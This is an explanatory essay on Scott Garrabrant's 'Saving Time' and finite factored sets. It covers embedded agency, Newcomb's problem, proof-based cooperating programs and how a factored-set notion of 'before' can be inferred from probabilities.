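# Scott Garrabrant's "Saving Time": causal loops, abstraction and finite factored sets

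## What the essay claims and the ideas it relies on

*Saving Time* is a short essay on time, causality and agency by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He published it on 18 May 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post their work. Garrabrant argues that reasoning about agents puts some causes after their effects, which creates loops in which something comes before itself. He hopes to remove these loops by allowing a rough description of a thing to come earlier than a detailed description of the same thing.

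*Saving Time* takes about four minutes to read and contains no proofs. In a note above the copy on MIRI's site, Garrabrant calls it a preamble to finite factored sets, a mathematical framework he presented in a talk that Sunday. He wrote for readers who already knew about causal graphs and Newcomb's problem, so he explains neither.

### Agents inside the world they act on

Garrabrant opens his talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) by explaining his motives. He wants to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad. To do that, he wants to work out how to align advanced AI, which means getting it to pursue what people want from it. For that he needs to be less confused about what agency is, and his main strategy is to develop a theory of embedded agents. These are agents that are part of the world they reason about and act on, so something else in that world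 can predict, copy or simulate them.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no controller, she is too small to store a full model of that world, and her choice of action is itself a fact about it. She can also reason about herself and change herself, since she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. The world is so much bigger than she is that it may contain other copies of her.

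Most existing theory describes agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which acts on and observes its environment from outside. For Emmy, even the standard way of evaluating an action can fail. It uses the probability of each outcome B given the action A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't do A, both probabilities are zero and the division is undefined.

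Demski and Garrabrant worry that researchers think about agency with the wrong basic concepts, and that developers may build powerful systems while still relying on them. They do not predict that some future AI system will fail because it is bad at puzzles of this kind. Roughly a month after the essay, in the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant told Daniel Filan that he sometimes feels this work will not be useful and that he should do something else (Filan). At other times, he runs into the same obstacles when thinking about more practical questions about AI.

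### Causal graphs

Garrabrant starts from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, whose central object is the causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from cause to effect. The Causal Incentives Working Group's *UAI 2023 tutorial* (2023) gives the example of a garden with three variables: whether it rains, whether the sprinkler runs, and whether the grass is green. Arrows run from the rain to the sprinkler (people water less in wet weather), from the rain to the grass, and from the sprinkler to the grass. An arrow means that intervening on the cause would change the effect. For example, if someone switched the sprinkler on or off while the rain stayed the same, the grass would change.

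Each variable has a probability that depends only on the variables whose arrows point into it, so the probability of a whole situation is a product:

P(rain, sprinkler, green) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(green | rain, sprinkler)

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler is off on 90% of rainy days, and the grass is green on 80% of rainy days when the sprinkler is off. Then it rains, the sprinkler is off and the grass is green on 21.6% of all days (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8).

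The recipe works because no arrow points into the rain, so its value comes first, then the sprinkler's, then the grass's. Two lamps that each respond to the other have no such starting point. If lamp one copies lamp two while lamp two does the opposite of lamp one, no state of the lamps fits. If each copies the other, "both on" and "both off" both fit, and the diagram doesn't determine how probable either is. A loop also prevents the arrows from giving an order in time. Garrabrant reads a path of arrows from X to Y as meaning that X is before Y, so every variable on a loop would come before itself.

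The causal loop in ordinary feedback disappears when each variable is given a time. A heater warms a room and the warmth switches the heater off, so temperature and heater form a loop. With times attached, the temperature at nine o'clock affects the heater at a minute past, which affects the temperature at two minutes past. Garrabrant mentions diagrams with such loops and suggests they could be regarded as flattened pictures of a system with an extra dimension of time.

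### Newcomb's problem and a second order of events

Dates are less help with the first case he discusses. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked readers to imagine a being they trust almost completely to predict their choices. An agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Before the agent chooses, the being has already made its prediction and either put the money in the opaque box or left it empty.

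| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two rules of choice give different answers for this table, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out. The rule of dominance favors taking both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whichever column the agent is in. The rule of maximizing expected payoff favors taking one box if the predictor is accurate enough. If it is right nine times in ten, an agent who takes one box can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, while an agent who takes both can expect 0.9 × $1,000 plus 0.1 × $1,001,000, or $101,000. One box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Causal decision theorists still take both boxes, because they hold that an agent should count only what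 its act brings about. They say that one-boxers end up richer because the problem happens to reward irrationality.

Garrabrant says people want to think of the decision as coming before the boxes are filled, although physically it comes after. He takes this as a hint that there may be a "logical" time in addition to physical time, which is the order in which events happen according to physics. Logical time would order facts, including the outputs of computations, by how they depend on one another, whatever their dates. For example, what every working calculator displays for 7 × 8 depends on the fact that the answer is 56, which would be true without any calculators.

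The step from the puzzle to a second kind of time can be disputed. Garrabrant assumes that the agent should not decide as though it could change nothing, but a convinced two-boxer thinks the agent cannot change what is in the opaque box. A commenter on the essay, TAG, also objected that Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment, and that anyone who builds a version of it must first put in assumptions about time and causality and will only get the same assumptions back. This seems right as a warning against drawing conclusions about physics. It is a weaker objection to a theory of embedded agents, because one program can actually run a copy of another before the other acts.

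### Time as causality, and as the medium of learning

Garrabrant's best attempt at a short description of time is that time is causality. In a causal graph, the arrows run from earlier variables to later ones, so understanding the arrows means understanding the order. In his talk he uses "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably, though he allows that there may be more to say philosophically about the difference. Much of the essay's argument relies on equating the two, since this turns a puzzle about what depends on what into a puzzle about time. A reader who distinguishes them could accept everything he says about dependence and still conclude that it poses no problem for time.

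He adds that learning and commitment happen over time. As it passes, he writes, "opportunities are destroyed and knowledge is created". He gives no examples, but two simple ones are a student who sees the exam questions on Friday and so could not have used them on Thursday, and a couple who sign a lease on Monday and so have fewer flats to choose from on Tuesday. Garrabrant suspects that many models of learning are subtly confused because they rest on a confused notion of time. He applies this criticism to logical induction, a method he and several colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He told Filan that it builds everything on time, when he doesn't yet know what time is.

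### "Agency is time travel"

Garrabrant gives a short definition of agency, "agency is time travel", by which he means that the future can affect the past through an agent. The agent models the consequences of its possible actions and chooses based on them, so in a sense the consequence causes the action.

A woman reads at eight in the morning that it will rain at five. She pictures herself walking home wet without an umbrella and dry with one, so she takes the umbrella. At five it rains, and she gets home dry. If asked why she took the umbrella, she would say that it was going to keep her dry at five. The consequence explains the act, even though the act came nine hours earlier and the umbrella physically kept her dry.

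A causal graph of this story has a loop, with one arrow from getting home dry to taking the umbrella and another arrow back. The rain is not part of the loop, since taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather. The loop arises because a single variable, "getting home dry", stands for both what she forecast at eight about her walk and how the walk turned out. If each has its own variable, the arrows run from forecast to umbrella to outcome, and there is no loop.

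Later work gives the backward arrow a more exact meaning. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes a Mr Jones who runs his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and who likely wouldn't if the grass needed no water. The paper keeps the ordinary arrow from sprinkler to grass and adds a second layer above it, with one node for Mr Jones's watering policy and one for how the grass responds to water. The backward arrow runs from the grass's response to the policy. Someone could test this by sowing grass that needs less water, which may change his habits, but only if he has a chance to adapt. If someone tampers with the lawn itself once his policy is fixed, the sprinkler runs as before.

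Commenters on the essay made much the same point against Garrabrant's slogan. Pattern noted that an agent can be wrong about the future, in which case the cause of its action is an error, or else its past observations and records. Pattern's example was a stock-trading bot with a wrong formula in its code. Another commenter, TAG, argued that if agents could act on the actual future, nobody would die in an accident or lose money on the stock market. The umbrella case supports their point. If the forecast is wrong and the evening is dry, the woman still takes her umbrella at the same time and for the same reason, even though there is no evening rain to cause her to take it.

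Garrabrant in effect accepts much of this. Later in the essay, he distinguishes an abstract model of the consequences, which comes before the choice, from the actual physical consequences, which come after it. On this account, nothing travels back from five o'clock to eight, and "time travel" is a figure of speech. The LessWrong user Vika praised the phrase as an "intuition pump" in a review for the site's retrospective on 2021, which seems about right.

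The remaining dispute is over how the model relates to the consequence. For Pattern and TAG they are two separate things, one in a head and one in the street, and there was never a loop to remove. Garrabrant wants to treat them as a coarse and a fine version of one thing, the way "it rained" is a coarse version of an hourly rainfall record. A mistaken forecast fits this badly, because nobody can work out from a dry evening that the morning's forecast said rain, as they could work out from the hourly record whether it rained. When Filan raised this difficulty, Garrabrant agreed that a person's model is not a strict function of reality. He answered that exact cases may still exist, where the same algorithm runs in several places, and that two calculators are effectively tied together in a high-level picture of the world. So the claim looks weakest for umbrellas, where two separate variables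 are enough, and strongest for predictors that run a copy of the agent.

In the same interview he tried a more careful version of the slogan. In an agent's own ordering of events, the fact that it is going to eat causes it to drive to the store, while in physical time the driving comes first. He suggested that agency might be where different notions of time conflict, but called this a vague hope.

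### The two problems Garrabrant names

If a logical order exists alongside the physical one, nobody knows where it comes from or how anyone could learn it. Garrabrant mentions this problem in one sentence and sets it aside. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, doubted that the logical order was much like time. A program that reasons about the world has to go through the relevant events in some order, often opposite to the physical one. But Nesov thought this order belonged to one particular way of computing the answer and revealed little about the situation itself. A year later he said he had come to take the idea more seriously.

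Garrabrant spends the rest of the essay on the loops. Someone who simulated Newcomb's problem atom by atom would see the boxes fill before the decision, and that order is right in a useful sense. But Garrabrant thinks the agent, who is made of the same atoms, should treat the decision as coming first. Combining the two orders creates a loop, in which the filling comes before the decision and the decision comes before the filling. One way to avoid this is to treat each order as correct from its own perspective, one agent-first and the other physics-first. Garrabrant accepts that there are many systems of time in this sense and hopes they connect in predictable ways, but he does not think this removes every loop.

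## Newcomb's problem, programs that cooperate by proof, and the trouble with causal graphs

Newcomb's problem is the easier case for separating the agent's order of events from the physicist's, because neither order contains a loop on its own. Garrabrant told Filan that the standard problem feels loopy only because logical and physical time seem to run in different directions. If the predictor is perfect, he said, what the agent does is a single thing at one point in logical time, and it goes into both how the predictor fills the boxes and how the agent chooses.

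The problem gets harder when the agent can also examine the predictor. If the agent partly simulates the predictor and learns its prediction, the agent's action depends on a prediction of that same action. A contrary agent could do the opposite of whatever prediction it saw, so no prediction it could see would be right. An agent also cannot run a complete simulation of itself as one small part of its own computation. Garrabrant concludes that whatever an agent sees of its own future action must leave something out. For example, it might find a proof that it will take one box, but it could not see every step of the computation that leads it to do so.

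In the essay, Garrabrant makes the case against separate orders with a different example, a pair of programs called FairBots.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play once and neither can see how the other decides, the standard advice is to defect. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains what changes when the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if its opponent's code exactly matches its own. Two copies of it cooperate with each other, but an extra space in one of them would make both defect.

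A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its move, but two such programs would never finish, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines a program called FairBot that searches for a proof instead. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so these axioms are enough to reason about what a program does and what is provable. If everything provable from these axioms about programs is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

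When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as with the two lamps that copy each other. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s implies that the FairBots cooperate. Löb's theorem is that if the axioms prove "if □S, then S", they also prove S, where □S means "there is a proof of S".

Let A be "program 1 cooperates" and B be "program 2 cooperates". Barasz and colleagues give a derivation that they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, and every line of it is provable in Peano arithmetic:

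1. If □A then B, and if □B then A. (This is how FairBot works.)
2. If □A and □B, then A and B. (This follows from line 1.)
3. If □(A and B), then □A and □B. (A proof of both gives a proof of each.)
4. If □(A and B), then A and B. (This combines lines 2 and 3.)
5. A and B. (This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.)

Both programs therefore find the proofs they need, and both cooperate. They don't need identical code, and can even be written in different programming languages. They cooperate rather than defect because FairBot acts on a proof of *cooperation*. The same five-line argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that two programs would both defect if each defected on finding a proof of the other's defection and otherwise cooperated.

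A program that actually runs has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) covers a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a length k. If k is too small to complete any proof, both programs defect. Critch proved that they cooperate once k is large enough, though one might expect each program to search in vain up to any limit. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem. He also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of cooperation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

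Garrabrant wants to say that each program's cooperation in some sense causes the other's. Intervening on one program gives some support for this. If we replace program 2 with one that always defects, program 1 finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. The same happens if we replace program 1 instead, so there seems to be a causal arrow in each direction.

Garrabrant considers giving each program its own order of events, as with the agent and the physicist, but isn't satisfied. He thinks the loop is an important part of what is going on, and he isn't sure which order he would give to which program. In Newcomb's problem, physics supplies one of the two orders, but two FairBots could run at the same moment in separate rooms, and then neither physics nor their code would put one first.

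There is a causal loop between the programs only if "program 2 cooperates" refers to what program 2's code computes, whatever the machine then does. This reading is reasonable, since program 1 tries to prove a statement about what the code computes. If the phrase refers to the machine's actual output, there is no loop, because program 1 would still cooperate if a fault flipped that output at the last moment. Replacing program 2 changes its source code, which program 1 reads, but a graph with the two source codes as causes and the two actions as effects has no loop.

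The loop also depends on the programs using proofs. Levine describes work by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer on programs that simulate each other but, with some small probability, act without simulating. Eventually one of the nested simulations does this, and its result passes outward through the simulations that contain it, so the sequence has a starting point and no loop.

Using a separate variable for each moment removed the heater's loop, but it doesn't help with the FairBots because their loop doesn't unfold over time. In *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025) mention newer graphical models that allow cycles, but such a model would keep the loop that Garrabrant wants to remove.

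### Putting the rough version first

To fix this, Garrabrant splits the thing that seems to come before itself into a rough version and a detailed version, and puts the rough one first.

| Case | Comes first | Comes next | Comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a forecast | An abstract model of the consequences | The choice | The actual consequences |
| Newcomb's problem | An abstract model of the action | The filling of the boxes | The action in full detail |
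| Two FairBots | An abstract proof of cooperation | | The full runs of both programs |

In Newcomb's problem, this remedy fits both orders into one timeline. The rough fact that the agent takes one box comes before the box is filled, as the agent wants to think, and the agent's hand movements come after, as the physicist observes. For the FairBots, the remedy removes the need to choose which program goes first. The five-line argument covers both programs and comes before both runs, including all the failed proofs that each program tries.

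Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already proposed something similar. His *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone has inspected every transistor in both but hasn't done the multiplication, and knows only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. In an ordinary causal graph, the two displays should be independent once the machines have been fully inspected. Each answer has a 50% chance on each display, so the graph gives a 25% chance of 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune, even though the calculators should agree. Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

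Yudkowsky then treats a decision the same way. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. At seven o'clock the predictor copies him, runs the copy to see what it chooses, and fills the box accordingly. At eight the original Andy chooses. Yudkowsky adds one node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both the copy's choice and the original's. The box then depends on the decision, with no arrow running backward from eight o'clock to seven.

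This is close to what Garrabrant told Filan about a perfect predictor, and for that case Yudkowsky's node seems to be enough. Yudkowsky's node stands for someone's uncertainty about a computation, and he warns against reading it as an abstract object that acts on the physical world. An agent who knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would not need it. Garrabrant instead wants the rough decision to be a less detailed description of the same action, so that one theory of time covers both.

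Yudkowsky's device also works less neatly when the predictor only approximates Andy. He then draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, because changing the computation would change the prediction but not vice versa. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that the trouble lies in using causal graphs for facts about mathematics. He writes that separating decision theory from such graphs is beyond the ambition of his essay. Garrabrant later attempted something similar, and told Filan that his approach was to "throw all the graphs away".

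### Is this order really a kind of time?

Vladimir Nesov objected that such an order belongs only to one way of computing the answer, and his objection fits the FairBots well. Their two rules are constraints on A and B, and the task is to find values that satisfy both. Nesov compared the supposed time to the construction of a Kleene fixpoint, in which a solver starts with no information and keeps applying the rules to the latest result until nothing changes. On this view, "the proof comes before the runs" describes how someone works out what the programs do, not an order in the constraints themselves.

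In May 2022, Nesov partly changed his mind and wrote that perhaps agents *should* reason in a way that fits a logical time, and not merely be describable that way. He gave more detail that month in a comment on johnswentworth's LessWrong post *Against Time in Agent Models*. He orders partial observations of a computation by how much information they hold, with the less informative ones earlier, and allows only statements that stay true as the observations become more complete. An agent that reasons with such statements never has to take back what it has learned as it makes further decisions.

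This order also runs from rough to detailed, so Nesov ended up closer to Garrabrant than he started. This is weak support so far, because when another commenter asked how the idea compared with finite factored sets, Nesov replied that he had "just a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study".

### What goes wrong when a graph includes a summary

Garrabrant thinks a causal graph containing both the rough and detailed versions would fail to put them in one order, partly because of how people learn graphs from data. In Pearl's work, he most admires a method for inferring an order in time from statistics. The method relies on independence between variables, which means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. It usually assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from coincidence.

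A summary breaks this assumption because the detail fully determines it. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using a list of numbers, their mean, and the mean plus random noise. Suppose two thermometers read 18 and 22 degrees, and a faulty display shows their mean, 20, plus a random error. The natural graph has an arrow from the readings to the mean and another from the mean to the display.

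If the mean is known, the two readings don't help predict the display, so the graph should have no arrow between the readings and the display. But if the readings are known, the mean doesn't help either, since it can be calculated from them, so there should be no arrow between the mean and the display. This leaves the display unconnected, which falsely implies that it has nothing to do with the temperature. No graph of these three variables matches all of their independences.

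In the thermometer example, the extra independence remains whatever the temperatures and however large the error, so this failure doesn't depend on unlucky numbers. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes how the PC algorithm, a standard method for learning graphs, deletes both links to the last of three variables related in this way. An example from Gorbach and colleagues does depend on particular numbers. It uses two independent quantities, their sum and their difference. The sum and the difference are independent of each other only if the two quantities follow bell curves and vary by exactly the same amount, so a small change in how much either one varies would reveal the connection.

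Pearl's framework still allows summaries. In his structural models, each variable is a function of its direct causes and some independent background noise, so a modeler can write "mean = sum of the readings divided by two". Anyone who already has the right equations can use them to work out what an intervention would do. Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan that parts of Pearl's work allow determinism, but complained that it is much harder to infer causes from data in those parts.

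Researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Gorbach and colleagues list several methods, including a 1988 procedure that removes deterministic variables from some graphs without losing information and a 2024 method that leaves some of them out without changing which causal effects can be worked out. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) covers earlier algorithms that detect deterministic relations while searching for a graph. Those algorithms can only narrow the answer to a group of graphs that fit equally well, and they assume that no hidden variable affects more than one observed variable. Another approach treats a list of measurements as one variable. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness can fail within such a list, for instance among neighboring points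 on a climate map, and still hold between lists.

Many of these repairs remove the summary or merge it with other variables. That is fine for a climate scientist, but Garrabrant needs to keep the summary separate because it comes first. Work on causal abstraction does keep it separate, by using one graph for the detail, another for the summary, and a rule for translating between them. But the two graphs don't give a single order in which a rough decision comes before a detailed one.

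D-separation, a 1990 rule for reading independences off a graph that includes deterministic variables, might get around this. The 2023 paper on time series presents it as the way to describe the extra independence in its three-variable example, but Garrabrant and colleagues write that it does not cover their very similar one. Even if it does cover that example, the rule applies to a graph whose arrows are already in place, and Garrabrant's essay includes a separate objection to which way those arrows point.

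### Which way the arrow points, and which copy it leaves from

People calculate a mean from readings, so the natural arrow runs from detail to summary, but the remedy needs an arrow from summary to detail. Filan gave the example of a Go player whose idea of what will happen is a summary of what does happen. Arrows then run from the outcome to the idea, from the idea to the move, and from the move to the outcome, which brings back the loop. Garrabrant answered that if there had to be an arrow, it should go from the rough model to the outcome. If he had to use graphs, he would at least want an undirected line between the two, to show that they are logically connected without either causing the other.

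One can reverse the arrow mathematically by picking a mean at random and then picking two readings with that mean. With the right probabilities, the results look just like real thermometer data. In Newcomb's problem, the rough decision "one box" would come first, with arrows to the filling of the boxes and to the detailed action.

Finally, Garrabrant argues that this doesn't settle the matter. Once the detailed action is in the graph, anyone can add a variable after it that records which boxes the agent took. This second summary always agrees with the first, so it adds no new possibilities, and Garrabrant asks what prevents someone from swapping the two. The first summary comes before the boxes are filled, so after a swap the filling depends on a variable that comes after the action, and the loop returns.

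A commenter on the essay replied that the two copies play different roles in the model, and that one could always add a node as a common cause of both. A defender of Pearl could add that interventions tell copies apart. Turning a thermostat's dial to 20 warms the room, while painting "20" on the thermometer does not, even if the two have always agreed. This test works well when the copies are physically separate, like a prediction stored in the predictor's memory and the agent's later choice. It works less well when one copy is a summary of the action, because nobody can change whether the agent took one box without changing what the agent did.

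In Pearl's graphs, each variable depends on particular others. Garrabrant holds that there is nothing real about a variable beyond the information it carries, so if two variables always carry the same information, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third depends on. He told Filan that this was probably his deepest disagreement with Pearl, and that determinism might even be a distraction from it.

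## How finite factored sets define "before"

If a variable is just the information it carries, a theory of time can start from possible worlds and treat every way of dividing them up as a variable. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) builds such a theory for finite sets of worlds. Four worlds, the two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, are enough to show how it works.

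### Questions, factors and histories

A partition divides the worlds into non-overlapping parts, so it amounts to a question with one answer in each world. Three partitions of the strings matter most here:

- First bit: {00, 01} and {10, 11}
- Second bit: {00, 10} and {01, 11}
- Match (do the two bits match?): {00, 11} and {01, 10}

A set of four worlds has 15 partitions. The finest puts each string in its own part, so knowing the part identifies the string. The coarsest, called the trivial partition, puts all four strings in one part and so doesn't distinguish between them.

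A factorization is a set of nontrivial partitions, called factors, such that every way of choosing one answer from each factor fits exactly one world. When the worlds are the two-bit strings, the first bit and whether the bits match form a factorization. "The first bit is 1 and the bits differ" fits only 10, and the other three combinations also fit one string each. The first bit and "is it 00?" don't form a factorization, because no string both starts with 1 and is 00.

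The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that together determine its value. If the factors are first bit and match, the history of each contains only itself. The history of second bit contains both, because you can't work out the second bit from the first unless you also know whether the bits match. The trivial partition has an empty history, and the other eleven partitions, including "which string is it?", have both factors in their history.

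One partition is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history is also larger. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. So the first bit and match are both strictly before the second bit. They are orthogonal, and neither is before the other.

These results depend on the choice of factors. The four strings have exactly four factorizations, and each gives a different order:

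| Factors | History of first bit | History of second bit | History of match | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit, match | First bit | Both factors | Match | Second bit comes last |
| First bit, second bit | First bit | Second bit | Both factors | Match comes last |
| Second bit, match | Both factors | Second bit | Match | First bit comes last |
| Which string | Which string | Which string | Which string | All three tie |

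Larger sets offer far more choice, with 1,681 factorizations for eight worlds and about 182 billion for sixteen.

*Finite Factored Sets* gives a bigger example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbors. If the factors are the starting states of the cells, the history of a cell's state contains 9 starting cells after one step and 25 after two. A cell's state is strictly before its state one step later, so here the order agrees with the steps of the game. The commenter cousin_it asked whether another factorization could put a later step first. Garrabrant agreed that a large Game of Life computation has "an obnoxious number" of factorizations, each with its own meaning of "before".

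### Why a summary never comes after the detail

The definition of history assumes that there is always one smallest set of factors that settles a question. Suppose two sets of factors, C and D, each settle the question. If two worlds agree on the factors C and D share, then there is a third world that matches the first on every factor in C and the second on every factor outside C, because factors combine freely. The third world also matches the second on all of D, since the first two worlds agree on the shared factors. The question therefore has the same answer in all three worlds, so the shared factors are enough to settle it. It follows that the smallest set lies inside every other set that settles the question.

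Garrabrant uses this to prove that if X is coarser than Y, then X is before Y. The factors in Y's history determine Y, and Y determines X, so those factors also determine X. X's history is the smallest set of factors that determines X, so it must be contained in Y's history.

This rules out the unwanted arrow from detail to summary. In the thermometer example, no factored set can put the pair of readings strictly before their mean. But "before" allows ties, so whether a summary comes strictly before the detail depends on the factors. If each thermometer's reading is a factor, the mean and the pair both depend on both readings, so they have the same history, and each single reading is strictly before the mean. If the factors are instead the mean and the gap between the readings, the mean is strictly before the pair.

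### Two copies, one place in time

Garrabrant's swapping argument against graphs relied on two variables that always carry the same information. In a factored set, two such variables divide the worlds in the same way, so they are the same partition. They therefore have the same history and the same place in time, and swapping them changes nothing.

The drawback of this definition is what Garrabrant calls "variable nonrealism". In the comments under *Finite Factored Sets*, cousin_it showed how odd this can be. Bob opens ten envelopes and then tells Alice what was in three of them. If the contents of the envelopes are the factors, Alice's knowledge has three factors in its history and Bob's has ten. Her knowledge is therefore strictly before his, although she got it later and from him. The order would be the same if Alice had opened three envelopes and told Bob what was in them.

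Paul Christiano, a coauthor of the FairBot paper, agreed that "causal" was not quite the right word for this relation but defended the definition. If Alice could mishear Bob in some possible world, her belief and the envelopes' contents are different partitions, and her belief need no longer come before Bob's. If she can't mishear him in any possible world, nobody could change her belief without changing the envelopes. Garrabrant endorsed this view, at least provisionally. Since real people can always mishear, the odd result mostly concerns idealized agents and exact copies.

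In another of cousin_it's examples, Alice also looks into an envelope that she keeps to herself. Her knowledge is then not before Bob's, but it comes before his if she later forgets what she saw in it. Garrabrant partially agreed with the complaint and said it was part of why he spoke of time rather than causality. He was retreating from the essay, which describes time as causality.

### Inferring the order from frequencies

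The definition so far requires someone to choose the factors. Garrabrant also wants to infer the order from data, without taking any particular variables as given.

Suppose a sender transmits a bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, and a noisy line flips it with probability 0.2, whatever the bit is. Writing the sent bit first and the received bit second gives these probabilities:

| String | Calculation | Probability |
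|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 01 | 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 |

A statistician who sees only the strings and their probabilities, and uses Pearl's method with the two bits as variables, would find that the bits are dependent. Both are 1 in 24% of cases, while independence would give 0.3 × 0.38, or 11.4%. She can't tell from this whether the first bit affects the second, the second affects the first, or something else affects both.

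Garrabrant's method also considers the variable "match", which is whether the two bits are equal. The first bit is independent of match, because the probability that the first bit is 1 and the bits match is 0.24, which is 0.3 × 0.8. The second bit is not independent of match, because the probability that it is 1 and the bits match is also 0.24, while 0.38 × 0.8 is 0.304. If the independence of the first bit and match reflects orthogonality, the first bit must be strictly before the second.

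This has to hold in every model that fits, including models with more worlds than anyone can tell apart. In one of Garrabrant's examples, someone flips a biased coin, then rolls a six-sided die on heads or a ten-sided die on tails. An observer can distinguish 16 outcomes, but Garrabrant's model has three factors, the coin and what each die would show, which give 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 worlds.

The proof is short all the same. Take any model in which first bit is orthogonal to match and both answers to match are possible, and write H for a history:

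1. H(first) and H(match) share no factor, and H(match) isn't empty. (A partition with an empty history has the same answer in every world.)
2. The second bit and match together settle the first bit, so every factor in H(first) is in H(second) or H(match).
3. No factor in H(first) is in H(match), so H(first) lies inside H(second).
4. The first and second bits together settle match, so the same reasoning puts H(match) inside H(second).
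5. H(second) therefore contains all of H(first) and at least one more factor, from H(match). The first bit is strictly before the second.

Garrabrant also interprets this order as ranking concepts by how basic they are. In his example, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, he calls the symbol "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" otherwise. Color is strictly before whether the symbol is grue or bleen, so in this formal sense color is the more basic concept.

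### The fundamental theorem

The link between orthogonality and probability is a result that Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. It concerns distributions that factorize, which means that the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its answers to the factors, as 0.56 is 0.7 × 0.8. The theorem is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when, in every distribution that factorizes and for all answers x, y and z,

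P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

The equation means that someone who already knows Z learns nothing about Y from X.

Two questions are orthogonal given Z if their conditional histories share no factor, whatever the answer to Z. A question's conditional history is the smallest set of factors that settles it among the worlds still possible and that the new information doesn't link to the remaining factors. For example, learning that the second bit is 0 leaves the worlds 00 and 10, where the first bit is 1 exactly when the bits differ. This links the two factors, first bit and match, so each now has both factors in its conditional history and they are no longer orthogonal.

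Conditional facts can also order longer chains. A three-bit example in the paper could describe a message sent over a noisy line, which the receiver then forwards over a second noisy line. The method places the sent bit first, then the received bit, then the forwarded bit. In the chat during *Finite Factored Sets*, Ramana Kumar wrote that he was formalizing the results in HOL, a computer system for checking proofs.

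### When independence is a coincidence

The theorem applies to every distribution that factorizes, but data come from only one. To infer orthogonality from data, Garrabrant has to assume that an independence reflects the structure of the process and not a coincidence in the probabilities. Pearl's method relies on a similar assumption, called faithfulness. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved that an independence must come from orthogonality if it still holds after every sufficiently small change in the factors' probabilities.

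Two fair bits show how the assumption can fail. If every string has probability 0.25, then first bit, second bit and match are pairwise independent. If first bit and match are orthogonal, the first bit is strictly before the second. If second bit and match are orthogonal, the same proof makes the second bit strictly before the first. The bits can't each be strictly before the other, so no factored set fits all three independences, even though two tosses of a fair coin are about as simple as a process can be. Match is independent of each toss only because the coins are exactly fair. If one coin lands heads 51% of the time, match is no longer independent of the other toss.

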